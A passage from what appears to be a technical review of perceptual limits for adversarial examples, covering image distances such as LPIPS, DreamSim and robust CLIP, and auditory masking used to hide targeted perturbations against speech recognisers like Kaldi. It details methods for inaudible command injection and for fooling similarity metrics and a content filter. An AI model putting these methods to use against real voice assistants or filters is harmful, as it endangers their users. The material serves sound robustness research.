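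Adding a warp of at most 0.4 pixels to the noise made the attack stronger and, by both metrics, left the images closer to the originals. This is probably because further changes no longer improve the attack's loss once the model makes an error, and warp and noise together cause that error sooner. A larger warp strengthens the attack further, but the images are then no closer to the originals than with noise alone.

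Jordan and colleagues also put LPIPS directly into Carlini and Wagner's penalty attack, with no limit on noise or warping. Noise alone and noise combined with warping both fooled an adversarially trained network on every image they tried, but the combined attack ended with an LPIPS distance 32% lower. Unlimited noise can already turn any picture into any other, so warping made no new images possible, and the noise-only attack must have missed better solutions. Describing changes in a way that suits images can therefore help the search even when it doesn't expand the set of possible results.

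Laidlaw and colleagues found that on ImageNet-100, the images vulnerable to L_2 attacks only partly overlapped with those vulnerable to StAdv. LPA could fool the classifier on nearly all the images in each group, and on others as well.

### Unnoticed changes and natural-looking ones

Some papers on perceptual attacks claim that viewers won't notice any difference from the original image. Others make the weaker claim that the image looks natural, or that people would still classify it correctly. Success rates are comparable only between papers that make the same claim. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same distinction between their perceptual threat model and an unrestricted one, which allows any image that people and the classifier label differently. A conspicuous sticker that leaves the object recognisable is allowed only under the unrestricted threat model.

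Zhao and colleagues make the stronger claim for their colour attacks, while Hameed and György's results support only the weaker claim for SSIM. StAdv is harder to classify. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) reports a viewer study in which only 50.51% of responses judged StAdv's images the same as the originals. The chroma-shift attack warps only an image's colour components, and viewers spotted its changes less easily than StAdv's. It also had the lowest LPIPS distance of the six attacks compared on CIFAR-10, at 0.006.

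Attacks that work through a generative model tend to make only the weaker claim, that the image looks plausible. Laidlaw and colleagues mention one that alters features inside an image generator, and another that alters the compressed code inside an autoencoder, a network that learns to encode images and rebuild them. An attacker can also use a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps, and adjust each step with the classifier's gradient. The generator helps keep the result plausible as a photograph, but its pose, background or lighting may differ from the original. To claim that nobody would notice the change, the attacker also has to limit the distance from the original, using LPIPS or another measure, and show the results to viewers.

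## Whether image distances match human judgement and resist attack

An LPIPS limit treats all attacks alike only if changes of the same LPIPS size are about equally easy to see. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, using seven attacks: L_infinity, L_2, StAdv's warping, ReColorAdv's recolouring, an attack on the frequency components used in JPEG compression, and their own PPGD and LPA, with the distance computed using AlexNet.

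### A same-or-different test

Each participant saw a photograph from ImageNet-100 and an attacked copy, in random order. Each image stayed on screen for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them. The participant then said whether the two were the same or different. Laidlaw and colleagues call the share of "different" answers the perceptibility of an attack. They also mixed in pairs of identical images, and participants called 4.1% of those different.

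Every attack ran at three bounds, against a classifier trained to resist it. The table gives the perceptibility, with the bound in brackets.

| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_infinity | 7% (2/255) | 11% (4/255) | 39% (8/255) |
| L_2, pixel values from 0 to 1 | 8% (2.4) | 12% (4.7) | 51% (9.4) |
| JPEG | 6% (0.0625) | 16% (0.125) | 51% (0.25) |
| StAdv | 8% (0.025) | 17% (0.05) | 37% (0.1) |
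| ReColorAdv | 14% (0.03) | 42% (0.06) | 75% (0.12) |
| PPGD | 7% (0.25) | 9% (0.5) | 25% (1) |
| LPA | 14% (0.25) | 27% (0.5) | 45% (1) |

The paper mentions about 1,000 answers for each bound, but its total of 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs averages about 670 answers and 133 pairs per bound.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared how perceptible the attacks were to participants with the average distance between the original and attacked images. LPIPS with AlexNet matched the participants' judgements better than SSIM or L_2 did, with a correlation of 0.94. Even LPIPS with an untrained network did better than L_2. They did not include L_infinity in the comparison.

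### What the correlation leaves open

A correlation of 0.94 is high, but it is between averages. If viewers notice 27% of an attack's changes, each image could have a 27% chance of being noticed, or 27% of the images could be obvious to everyone and the rest to nobody. The average is the same in both cases, so it doesn't give a threshold for one viewer and one image. Laidlaw and colleagues accept in their definition that the true threshold may vary from image to image, but they use the same LPIPS bound for every image.

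Some of the correlation is also to be expected, because within any one attack a larger bound makes the change easier to see and increases almost any distance measure. A harder test is to hold the distance fixed and vary the attack. At an LPIPS bound of 0.5, viewers noticed 9% of PPGD's changes and 27% of LPA's. Some of PPGD's images may have ended well inside the bound, but threat models are defined by the bound, and here the same bound allowed changes of quite different visibility. Laidlaw and colleagues also describe bounds with the same label ("small", "medium" or "large") as similarly perceptible, but the share of changes that viewers noticed at the medium bounds ranged from 9% to 42%.

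Viewing conditions also matter. Participants noticed 39% of the L_infinity changes at 8/255, whereas more than 80% of Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed changes of that size in bird images, which they saw in several versions. People given more than a second to look would presumably notice more.

Most people who meet an adversarial image never see the original at all. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, therefore asked whether an image looks modified on its own. They count an attack as imperceptible if

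$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')]-\mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\,\big|\le\Delta$$

where $R_H$ is a viewer's rating of how modified an image looks, $x$ is an original image and $x'$ an attacked one. They set the tolerance $\Delta$ at 0.2. Six attacks without L_p limits, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, all failed this test with 346 participants. The criterion is again an average, so an attack could pass it with a few glaring images among many clean ones.

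Fazlija and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as an inexpensive first screen. It consistently flagged images from only four of the six attacks, so relying on it alone could have missed two attacks that people detected.

### Fooling LPIPS in both directions

LPIPS can go wrong by giving a small distance to images that look different, or a large distance to images that look the same. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, produced both errors on purpose. For the first, they took a source image $a$ and a very different target image $b$, and solved

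$$\min_x\ \|x-b\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(a,x)\le\epsilon$$

where $d$ is LPIPS and $\epsilon$ is the LPIPS distance between the source and a slightly noisy copy of it. The solution is the image nearest to the target that LPIPS puts no further from the source than a little noise would be. Over 30 photographs, the results were on average about 16 times as far from the source as the noisy copy was, measured by L_2, and they looked wildly different from it.

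For the opposite error, they maximised the LPIPS distance while keeping the L_2 change small. With features from the VGG network, the distance reached 3.12 times the average between different photographs in the dataset, although the attacked image still looked much like the source. With SqueezeNet features, it reached 1.74 times that average.

Both attacks work because LPIPS is far more sensitive to some small changes to an image than to others of the same size. Kettunen and colleagues found that, on 64-by-64 images, the small change that raises LPIPS most had about 112 million times the effect of an equally large change that raises it least. PPGD's step formula uses the same difference in sensitivity.

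Older distances can also be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* took pairs of images that a distance had ranked by closeness to a reference, and used small perturbations to reverse the ranking. This worked on a significant share of samples for L_2 and SSIM as well as for learned distances, so replacing a learned distance with an older one would not solve the problem.

### Averaging over random transformations

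E-LPIPS, the repair that Kettunen and colleagues propose, applies the same random transformation to both images before comparing them:

$$d_{\text{E-LPIPS}}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[d_{\text{LPIPS}}(T(x),T(y))\big]$$

The transformation $T$ combines small shifts, flips, reordered colour channels, changes in brightness and reductions in size. E-LPIPS also compares the raw pixels and every convolutional layer, randomly switches off 1% of the activations, and replaces the original network's max pooling with average pooling. A change has to fool the network under nearly every transformation at once.

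When Kettunen and colleagues repeated their first attack with full knowledge of the transformations, the images ended 3.0 times as far away as the noisy copy, rather than 16 times. Every ingredient reduced this figure, and in the order they added them, colour changes reduced it most, from 10.8 to 6.3. Their second attack could raise the distance to only 0.63 times the average distance between different photographs.

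This result is a little surprising, because random transformations had already failed as a defence for classifiers. Kettunen and colleagues suggest that LPIPS is harder to fool than a classifier because the attacker has to control all the activations in the network, rather than just change its output. That sounds plausible, but the evidence comes from only two attacks, both their own.

E-LPIPS is more robust than LPIPS and matches human judgement about as well. The comparison uses BAPPS, the dataset published with LPIPS, in which people saw an image patch and two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. Each distance is scored by its agreement with those choices. E-LPIPS scored 69.16%, between LPIPS with VGG (68.65%) and LPIPS with SqueezeNet (70.07%). People average 73.9%, and L_2 and SSIM get 63%. These scores are for unattacked images. The attack results measure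 how far images and distances moved, so they don't show how well E-LPIPS matches human choices under attack.

### Adversarial training for LPIPS

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) measured agreement with human judgements under attack. They used PGD at 8/255 to alter one of the two distorted patches in each BAPPS comparison. Averaged over the dataset's six kinds of distortion, LPIPS's agreement with them fell from 69.8% to 59.9%.

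R-LPIPS is LPIPS after adversarial training on BAPPS. Its agreement with human judgement was 69.2% without attack and 62.4% under attack. The training barely reduced agreement without attack, but it improved robustness by only 2.5 points. The gain may be small because, according to the published formula, the training adjusts only the weight on each channel and a small network that turns distances into choices. The features still come from an ordinary AlexNet.

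In a second experiment, the team changed ImageNet-100 images by up to 0.05 per entry to push LPIPS as high as possible, and nearly all the distances rose above 0.5. R-LPIPS gave the same images small distances, and its distances stayed below 0.5 even when the attack targeted it directly. Citing Laidlaw and colleagues, the team took 0.5 as the point where a change becomes visible, but viewers in the Mechanical Turk study missed most of the changes at that bound. Some of the large LPIPS distances also may not have been mistakes, because a limit of 0.05 is about 13/255, well above the 8/255 at which viewers noticed 39% of L_infinity changes.

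The low R-LPIPS values are hard to interpret too, because a distance can be low just because it is on a smaller scale. Kettunen and colleagues addressed this by dividing distances by the average distance between different photographs. The same problem affects a version of the LPA attack that uses R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS to limit changes, because the same bound allows larger changes if R-LPIPS gives smaller values. At a bound of 0.5, this version cut the accuracy of a perceptually trained CIFAR-10 classifier to 0.2%, compared with 9.8% for the original.

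### A distance with a proof

The evidence against DreamSim, a later learned distance, is much clearer. DreamSim combines three networks and compares two images using the cosine of the angle between their outputs. It was tuned on NIGHTS, a dataset of larger synthetic images in which people again chose which of two variations was closer to a reference. The variations differ in properties such as pose, colour, shape and the number of objects.

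*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) attacked the reference image. DreamSim matched 96.16% of the human choices before the attack, 46.27% after an L_2 change of 0.5 and 0.93% after a change of 2. DreamSim was wrong to change its choices at 0.5, because that change, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, is a third of a brightness level per colour value, which nobody could see.

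Their alternative, LipSim, comes with a guarantee. It uses a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output can't move further than its input did in L_2 terms. They trained this network to imitate DreamSim's outputs on ImageNet and then tuned it on NIGHTS. Write $f(x)$ for its output on the reference image, scaled to length 1, and $f(x_0)$ and $f(x_1)$ for its outputs on the two variations. If $M$ is the difference between the two distances from the reference, no change to the reference smaller than

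$$R=\frac{M}{\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2}$$

can reverse the choice. For example, if the distances differ by 0.1 and the outputs for the variations are 0.4 apart, the choice is safe up to an L_2 change of 0.25. Computing this takes no random sampling, unlike randomised smoothing.

Without attack, LipSim matched 85.58% of human choices, more than ten points below DreamSim. Its score fell to 72.20% after an L_2 change of 2 and 61.84% after a change of 3. The proof of robustness applies to much smaller changes, and at a radius of 0.42 it covered just 11.18% of the comparisons. Training LipSim to keep the two distances further apart raised this to 23.46% but lowered the score without attack to 82.89%.

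### Robust CLIP and the trade-off

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, report that this trade-off can disappear. They start from CLIP, a network that learned from captioned pictures to turn each image into a list of numbers, its embedding. One of their two training methods minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

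so that the new network $\phi$ gives an attacked image nearly the embedding that the original network $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ gave the clean one. This is the unsupervised method. The supervised one trains the network to keep attacked images in their correct ImageNet classes. Neither uses human similarity judgements. The similarity of two images is then the cosine between their embeddings.

They ran the same test on these networks and the earlier distances, using a strong version of PGD to alter the reference image by up to 4/255. The table gives the percentage of human choices each distance matched.

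| Distance | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2 | 0.5 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6 | 16.2 | 72.8 | 7.0 |
| LipSim, wide margin | 85.1 | 32.8 | 73.1 | 7.0 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| Robust CLIP, unsupervised | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| Robust CLIP, supervised | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| Robust CLIP, unsupervised, then tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |

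R-LPIPS does far worse here than in its own paper, even though the attack budget is half as large. The tests differ in which image they alter, and apparently in how they score, but the gap suggests that the original attack was weak. The comparison is slightly unfair to LipSim because its guarantee covers L_2 perturbations. After an L_2 change of 3, LipSim still matched 53.1% of the human choices in NIGHTS, but the tuned robust CLIP matched 81.6%.

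On NIGHTS, the trade-off between matching human judgement and resisting attack has almost disappeared. Adversarial training brought every CLIP network that Croce and colleagues tried closer to human judgement, and did the same for DINO, a network trained without captions. They suspect that the training suppresses features people can't see and leaves those tied to shape and meaning. The tuned version of CLIP is within a point of DreamSim on clean images. Longer attacks barely lowered its scores, and an attack that uses no gradients did no better, which makes a hidden weakness less likely. Unlike LipSim, it has no proof of robustness.

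On clean BAPPS images, the tuned version of robust CLIP scores highest of the distances in the table, but the attack reversed about six in ten of its correct choices, compared with about one in ten on NIGHTS. This is probably because the two versions in a BAPPS comparison are often nearly the same distance from the reference, so a small perturbation can change which one measures as closer. Unfortunately, BAPPS is more relevant than NIGHTS to attack budgets, because its blurs, noise and other low-level damage are more like the changes a budget has to measure.

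### The error that matters for a budget

All these scores under attack measure whether a small change to an image can disturb a distance. When the distance is used as an attacker's budget, the opposite error is worse, because the attacker can make large visible changes that still get a small distance. Stability doesn't prevent this, since a distance that gave every pair of images the same small value would be perfectly stable and would allow any change. LipSim's proof has the same gap. It limits how much a small change can alter the distance, but doesn't guarantee that a large visible change will produce a large distance.

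Croce and colleagues provide some evidence that distances in robust CLIP match human judgement better than those in ordinary CLIP. They started from a plain grey image and changed it until its embedding was as close as possible to that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP the result was meaningless noise, even though its embedding was close to the photograph's, while with robust CLIP it was a recognisable reconstruction.

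They also built a pornography filter that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. An attacker then altered explicit images by up to 8/255 to bring them close to harmless ones. The filter still caught 75.0% of the altered images with unsupervised robust CLIP, compared with 5.4% with DreamSim and 4.2% with ordinary CLIP. Tuning robust CLIP on NIGHTS again involved a trade-off, as the filter caught more of the altered images (78.8%) but fewer of the unaltered explicit ones (85.0%, down from 92.2%).

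A perceptual budget must be stricter than a filter, which only has to recognise what a picture shows, because the budget must also exclude visible changes that leave the subject recognisable. Neither the reconstructions nor the filter tests that requirement.

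## How auditory masking sets the limit for a sound

Each image distance gives a single number for a pair of images, and someone must then find the value at which people start to notice a difference. For sound, a more detailed limit, the masking threshold, was known before anyone attacked a speech recogniser. It is based on listening experiments and gives how strong an added sound can be, at each frequency and moment, before people hear it beside the sound already playing. If the model behind the threshold is right, a recording with a perturbation below it sounds unchanged.

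### Frequencies, decibels and Barks

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure values, often 16,000 per second in speech research. Masking depends on frequency, so the models cut the recording into short overlapping frames and apply a Fourier transform to each. The transform rewrites a frame as a sum of pure tones, and the list of their strengths is the frame's spectrum.

Strength is usually given in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. A sound with pressure $p$ has the level

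$$L=20\log_{10}\frac{p}{p_0}$$

where the reference pressure $p_0$ is 20 micropascals, which puts 0 dB near the faintest tone people can hear. Adding 20 dB multiplies the pressure by 10 and the power by 100. Painter and Spanias, in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, a review of audio compression, put the threshold of pain at about 140 dB.

Whether two sounds interfere depends on how the inner ear separates frequencies. Vibrations enter the cochlea, a fluid-filled spiral, and travel as a wave along the basilar membrane inside it. The wave from a pure tone grows to a peak at a place that depends on the tone's frequency, then dies away quickly. Nerve cells at each place respond mainly to frequencies close to the one that peaks there, so the ear acts like a row of overlapping filters.

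The width of one such filter is called a critical band. To measure it, experimenters play a narrow band of noise between two tones and move the tones apart. The level at which a listener detects the noise stays constant while the tones are within one critical band of each other, and drops rapidly once they are farther apart. Critical bands are about 100 Hz wide at frequencies up to 500 Hz, and about 20% of the centre frequency above that.

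The Bark scale measures frequency in critical bands. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the formulas used in the rest of this section, most of them in an appendix. They convert a frequency $f$ in hertz to Barks with

$$b(f)=13\arctan\Big(\frac{0.76f}{1000}\Big)+3.5\arctan\Big(\Big(\frac{f}{7500}\Big)^2\Big)$$

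Going from 200 to 300 Hz covers 0.96 Bark, but going from 5,000 to 5,100 Hz covers only 0.11.

### What the ear misses

Even in silence, a tone has to reach a certain level before anyone hears it. This threshold in quiet is approximately

$$\mathrm{ATH}(f)=3.64\Big(\frac{f}{1000}\Big)^{-0.8}-6.5\,e^{-0.6(f/1000-3.3)^2}+10^{-3}\Big(\frac{f}{1000}\Big)^4$$

in decibels. It is 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3.4 dB at 1 kHz and 51 dB at 15 kHz. The ear is most sensitive near 3.3 kHz, where the threshold is −5 dB.

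In simultaneous masking, one sound, the masker, raises the hearing threshold at nearby frequencies while it plays. A strong masker excites its part of the basilar membrane so much that a weaker sound there goes undetected. The effect also spreads into neighbouring critical bands, weakening with distance in frequency.

Noise masks a tone much better than a tone masks noise. In one experiment that Painter and Spanias describe, a narrow band of noise at 80 dB, centred on 410 Hz, could hide a tone of the same frequency up to 76 dB, 4 dB below the noise. In another, an 80 dB tone at 1 kHz could hide a band of noise around it only up to 56 dB, 24 dB below the tone.

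A loud sound can also mask weaker ones for 50 to 300 milliseconds after it stops, depending on its strength and duration. It can also mask a sound that comes just before it, but this effect is significant for only 1 or 2 milliseconds.

### From MP3 files to attacks

Engineers built masking models to make audio files smaller. Herre, Quackenbush and colleagues (2025) call this use a success story in *Perceptual Audio Coding*, a history of the field's first forty years. A compact disc uses 16 bits per sample, but Painter and Spanias cite an estimate that about 2 are enough to reproduce most high-fidelity audio with no audible difference. An encoder saves bits by rounding the spectrum more coarsely, which adds noise. The masking threshold determines how coarse the rounding can be in each part of the spectrum before the noise becomes audible.

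An attacker can put a perturbation where an MP3 encoder would put rounding noise. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) took their masking thresholds from the MP3 model. They trace that model to listening experiments by Zwicker and colleagues.

The procedure of Qin and colleagues is closer to psychoacoustic model 1 from the same standard, MPEG-1. Both estimate a separate threshold for each masker and add the powers of these thresholds. The standard recommends model 2 for MP3 and model 1 for two related formats, according to *Example Codec Perceptual Model*, a section of a textbook on audio coding.

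### Computing the threshold

Qin and colleagues use frames of $N=2{,}048$ samples, each starting 512 samples after the previous one. At 16,000 samples per second, a frame lasts 128 milliseconds and a new one starts every 32 milliseconds. A Hann window fades each frame in and out, because abrupt edges would add false frequencies to the spectrum. The Fourier transform then gives a value $s_x(k)$ for each frequency bin $k$, with bins 7.8 Hz apart.

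The next step converts these values to decibels and shifts them so that the loudest bin is at 96 dB:

$$p_x(k)=10\log_{10}\Big|\frac{s_x(k)}{N}\Big|^2,\qquad \bar p_x(k)=96-\max_k p_x(k)+p_x(k)$$

The shift is needed because a file contains numbers rather than physical pressures, and the threshold in quiet is a physical level. The perturbation $\delta$ gets the same shift as the original recording, so a component 50 dB weaker than the loudest bin of the original counts as 46 dB.

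The printed formula takes the maximum over frequencies only. If it were applied to each frame separately, the faint hiss in a pause would count as a 96 dB sound, and the threshold in quiet would correspond to a different real level in each frame. Taking the maximum over the whole recording makes more sense, and Schönherr and colleagues define their reference level that way.

The model then picks as maskers the bins that are at least as strong as both neighbours, reach the threshold in quiet, and are the strongest within half a Bark. A tone's energy leaks into adjacent bins, so the masker's level $P_m$ is the combined power of the bin and its two neighbours, in decibels.

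Full codec models separate tonal maskers from noise-like ones, which hide more. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone, so that the computed threshold errs on the low side. A masker at position $b_m$ on the Bark scale then sets the following threshold at position $b$:

$$T_m(b)=P_m-6.025-0.275\,b_m+S(b-b_m)$$

$$S(\Delta)=\begin{cases}27\,\Delta & \text{if }\Delta\le 0\\ -\big(27-0.37\max(P_m-40,\,0)\big)\,\Delta & \text{if }\Delta>0\end{cases}$$

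The terms before $S$ set the height of the threshold's peak, which is always below the masker's level. The spreading function $S$ describes how the threshold falls on either side of the peak. The threshold drops by 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies at any masker level, but drops more slowly towards higher frequencies if the masker is above 40 dB.

Last, the model converts all the thresholds at a given frequency from decibels to power, adds them to the threshold in quiet, and converts the sum back:

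$$\theta_x(f)=10\log_{10}\Big[10^{\mathrm{ATH}(f)/10}+\sum_m 10^{T_m(b(f))/10}\Big]$$

Two maskers that each set a threshold of 28 dB at the same frequency set a combined threshold of 31 dB. When one threshold is much higher than the rest, the others add little to the total. A perturbation is within the limit if its level $\bar p_\delta$ is below $\theta_x$ in every bin of every frame.

### A 60 dB tone at 1 kHz

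Suppose the only masker is a tone at 1 kHz with a level of 60 dB. Its position is $b_m=8.51$ Bark, so the terms before the spreading function give a peak of

$$60-6.025-0.275\times 8.51=51.6\ \text{dB}$$

1.2 kHz is at 9.70 Bark, 1.19 Bark above the tone. Because the tone is 20 dB above the 40 dB mark, the upper slope is 27 − 0.37 × 20 = 19.6 dB per Bark, and the threshold is 51.6 − 19.6 × 1.19 = 28.3 dB. 0.8 kHz is at 7.14 Bark, 1.37 Bark below the tone. The tone alone gives a threshold of 51.6 − 27 × 1.37 = 14.7 dB there, and adding the threshold in quiet raises it to 15.0 dB.

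The table gives the final thresholds in decibels, with a column for an 80 dB tone at the same frequency.

| Frequency | Distance from the tone | In quiet | With a 60 dB tone | With an 80 dB tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 kHz | −1.37 Bark | 4.2 | 15.0 | 34.7 |
| 1 kHz | 0 | 3.4 | 51.6 | 71.6 |
| 1.2 kHz | 1.19 Bark | 2.7 | 28.3 | 57.1 |
| 2 kHz | 4.59 Bark | −0.3 | −0.3 | 15.7 |

The tone's masking threshold is 13 dB higher at 1.2 kHz than at 0.8 kHz, although both frequencies are equally far from the tone in hertz. Part of the difference arises because 0.8 kHz is further from the tone on the Bark scale. If the threshold fell by 27 dB per Bark on both sides, it would be 19.5 dB at 1.2 kHz, about 5 dB higher than at 0.8 kHz. The threshold actually falls more gradually above the tone, which adds almost 9 dB.

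A tone masks higher frequencies more than lower ones because of how sound travels through the cochlea. High-frequency waves peak near the entrance and low-frequency waves peak further in. The wave from a 1 kHz tone passes and disturbs the places that respond to higher frequencies before it reaches its own peak. It then fades quickly, so it barely affects the places that respond to lower frequencies.

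A louder tone's masking extends to higher frequencies. Raising the tone from 60 to 80 dB raises the threshold by about 20 dB at 0.8 kHz, but by nearly 29 dB at 1.2 kHz. The 60 dB tone has no effect at 2 kHz, while the 80 dB tone raises the threshold there by 16 dB.

### Separate ceilings instead of one transport budget

With these settings, each frame has 1,025 bins, so a ten-second recording has more than 300,000 limits, all computed from the original sound. Leaving one bin untouched doesn't allow an attacker to make a larger change in another. In this respect, masking resembles an L_infinity budget with a different limit for each frequency and moment.

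A Wasserstein budget is a single limit on the total movement of brightness across an image, so an attacker can use much of it on a few conspicuous dots. A masking limit prevents the equivalent in sound, a loud click in a silent passage, because the limit there is close to the threshold in quiet. Masking limits are also based on decades of hearing experiments, while no comparable tests seem to exist for Wasserstein budgets.

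Unlike the usual LPIPS bound, the masking threshold varies with the recording, so the attacker's choice of recording matters. *Disappeared Command* (Xu, Zhu and Yang, 2022) uses a psychoacoustic model to search for the music that best masks an adversarial sound generated beforehand.

Transport distances have one advantage over the masking threshold because they can treat a small shift as a small change. Delaying a whole recording by half a millisecond makes no audible difference. But if the recording contains a 60 dB tone at 1 kHz, the delay turns each peak of the tone into a trough, and subtracting the original from the delayed copy leaves a tone at 66 dB, far above the ceiling of 51.6 dB. The masking limit measures this difference as if it were a separate sound, so it excludes the delay for much the same reason that L_p budgets exclude a one-pixel shift of an image.

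### Where the threshold can be wrong

The computation needs a playback level, but an attacker doesn't know how loudly someone will play the file. Codec designers have the same problem. Painter and Spanias say that designers usually assume the smallest possible signal plays at close to 0 dB, which is conservative for quiet to moderate listening.

Turning the volume down makes faint sounds harder to hear in quiet, but it can expose a sound hidden by upward masking. According to the formulas, an 80 dB tone at 1 kHz just hides an added tone of 57.1 dB at 1.2 kHz. If the listener turns the volume down by 20 dB, the added tone falls to 37.1 dB but the masking threshold falls to 28.3 dB, so the added tone is nearly 9 dB too loud to stay hidden.

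Hearing also varies between listeners. The formula for the threshold in quiet describes a young person with acute hearing, so it is strict for most people. The masking formulas describe typical listeners, so someone with better hearing may pick out sounds below the computed threshold.

The model can set its limit too high even though it treats every masker as a tone. For a tone at 1 kHz, the threshold peaks only 8.4 dB below the tone, but in the experiment with an 80 dB tone, noise had to be 24 dB weaker than the tone to stay hidden. The model also applies its limit to each bin separately, so noise that reached the limit in every bin within half a Bark of that tone would have a total level of about 81 dB, compared with the 56 dB that the tone hid in the experiment.

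In the codec scheme that Painter and Spanias present, engineers compare the noise in a critical band with the lowest threshold in that band. For the 80 dB tone, the lowest threshold within half a Bark is about 58 dB, which is much closer to the measured value. Speech is rarely a single pure tone, and its noise-like parts hide more, so the gap should usually be smaller than in this example. Painter and Spanias also cite work by Hall suggesting that the usual energy-based calculation may hold only if the masker's frequency range is at least as wide as that of the sound it hides. An attack may spread its perturbation across the whole spectrum, while the model represents the speech as a set of single tones.

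The long frames make the threshold inaccurate in time. If a loud word begins halfway through a 128-millisecond frame, the threshold computed for that frame also applies to the 64 milliseconds before the word, although the word can hide sounds in only the last 1 or 2 of them. Overlapping frames reduce this error, because noise well before the word also falls in earlier frames, where the threshold is lower. But noise just before the word is near the end of those frames, where the Hann window reduces it almost to zero, so their lower thresholds barely limit it. After a loud sound ends, the threshold is too low, because Qin and colleagues use only simultaneous masking and ignore the 50 milliseconds or more in which the sound would still hide weaker ones.

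Herre and Dick (2019), in *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding*, say that the common models cover only a small subset of what is known about hearing, and that they don't need to be perfect for compression. An attack needs a more accurate model, because a codec's rounding errors are a by-product of saving bits, whereas an attacker optimises the perturbation to change a transcript and can raise it to the masking threshold in any useful bin. The perturbation may then concentrate where the model allows too much, much as attacks on LPIPS exploit its blind spots. The experiments behind the thresholds mostly used plain tones and steady bands of noise, so they don't establish whether people would fail to notice a perturbation designed to change a machine's transcript.

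## Speech attacks hidden below the masking threshold

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, note that making a speech recogniser misspell a word is of little use to an attacker. They and most later researchers therefore study targeted attacks, in which the recogniser must output a sentence the attacker has chosen. Carlini and Wagner limited the perturbation's loudness without using a model of hearing, and their recordings became the baseline for attacks that use masking.

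### A limit on relative loudness

Their target was DeepSpeech, a neural network that outputs text letter by letter. It cuts a recording into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank. To get the text, merge repeated symbols and then delete the blanks, so that a, a, b, blank, blank, b becomes "abb". Many sequences of symbols produce the same text, and the loss adds up the probabilities of all of them:

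$$\ell(x,t)=-\log\sum_{\pi}\prod_i f(x)^i_{\pi_i}$$

Here $\pi$ runs over the sequences that reduce to the target text $t$, and $f(x)^i_{\pi_i}$ is the probability of symbol $\pi_i$ in frame $i$. This is the CTC loss, which recognisers like DeepSpeech also use in training.

Carlini and Wagner measure a perturbation $\delta$ by its peak relative to the peak of the recording:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)=20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}$$

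This is the L_infinity norm on a logarithmic scale. At −20 dB, for example, the perturbation peaks at a tenth of the recording's peak. The attack minimises $\|\delta\|_2^2+c\,\ell(x+\delta,t)$ under a ceiling on this level. It lowers the ceiling each time it succeeds and stops when it can't find another solution.

"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" reports attacks on 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten incorrect target sentences for each. Every attack succeeded, with perturbations averaging −31 dB, or 2.8% of the recording's peak. Longer targets needed slightly louder perturbations, by about 0.1 dB per character. Clips of classical music needed −20 dB, while making DeepSpeech output nothing took less than −45 dB. A refined loss, which stops optimising letters that are already transcribed as intended, lowered the average for speech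 to −38 dB. Recordings made with this loss fooled the recogniser only when it chose the most likely symbol in each frame.

Carlini and Wagner compare 31 dB with the difference between a person talking and the background noise in a quiet room. But people can hear that noise when nobody is talking, and they can hear the perturbation then too. The limit on the perturbation is the same for every audio sample, so the attack can add as much noise in a pause as in a loud vowel. When Qin and colleagues later played such recordings to listeners, 66% of the answers reported background noise, compared with 19% for untouched recordings.

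### Scaling the gradient by the room under the threshold

Schönherr and colleagues replaced the single ceiling with masking thresholds from the MP3 model. They attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser popular with researchers. They also partly reverse engineered the Amazon Echo's firmware and found signs that it used Kaldi too. Kaldi first turns each frame of sound into a logarithmic spectrum. A neural network then estimates how probable each phonetic state (a piece of a speech sound) is in that frame. Finally, a search through a dictionary and a grammar finds the most likely words.

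A target sentence doesn't determine what the network should output in each frame, because people can say the same sentence quickly or slowly. The attack therefore starts with forced alignment, a procedure that engineers normally use when training recognisers. It finds the timing at which the target text best fits the original recording, for example by placing an "s" where the recording already hisses. This gives a target state for every frame. If no alignment fits, the attack divides the recording evenly among the states.

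The attack requires the gradient of the loss with respect to each raw audio sample. Some earlier attacks altered the features and then had to reconstruct a sound from them. Schönherr and colleagues avoid this by treating feature extraction as extra layers in front of the network, which works because every step has a simple derivative. Windowing multiplies each sample by a fixed weight, and the Fourier transform is a weighted sum. The squared magnitude $a^2+b^2$ has derivatives $2a$ and $2b$, and the derivative of a logarithm is one over its argument. Multiplying these derivatives together gives the gradient with respect to the waveform.

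The masking threshold comes in just after the Fourier transform, where the gradient has a value for each frame $t$ and frequency $k$. Let $H$ be the threshold and $D$ the level of the change made so far, both in decibels. The room left is

$$\Phi^*(t,k)=H(t,k)-D(t,k)+\lambda$$

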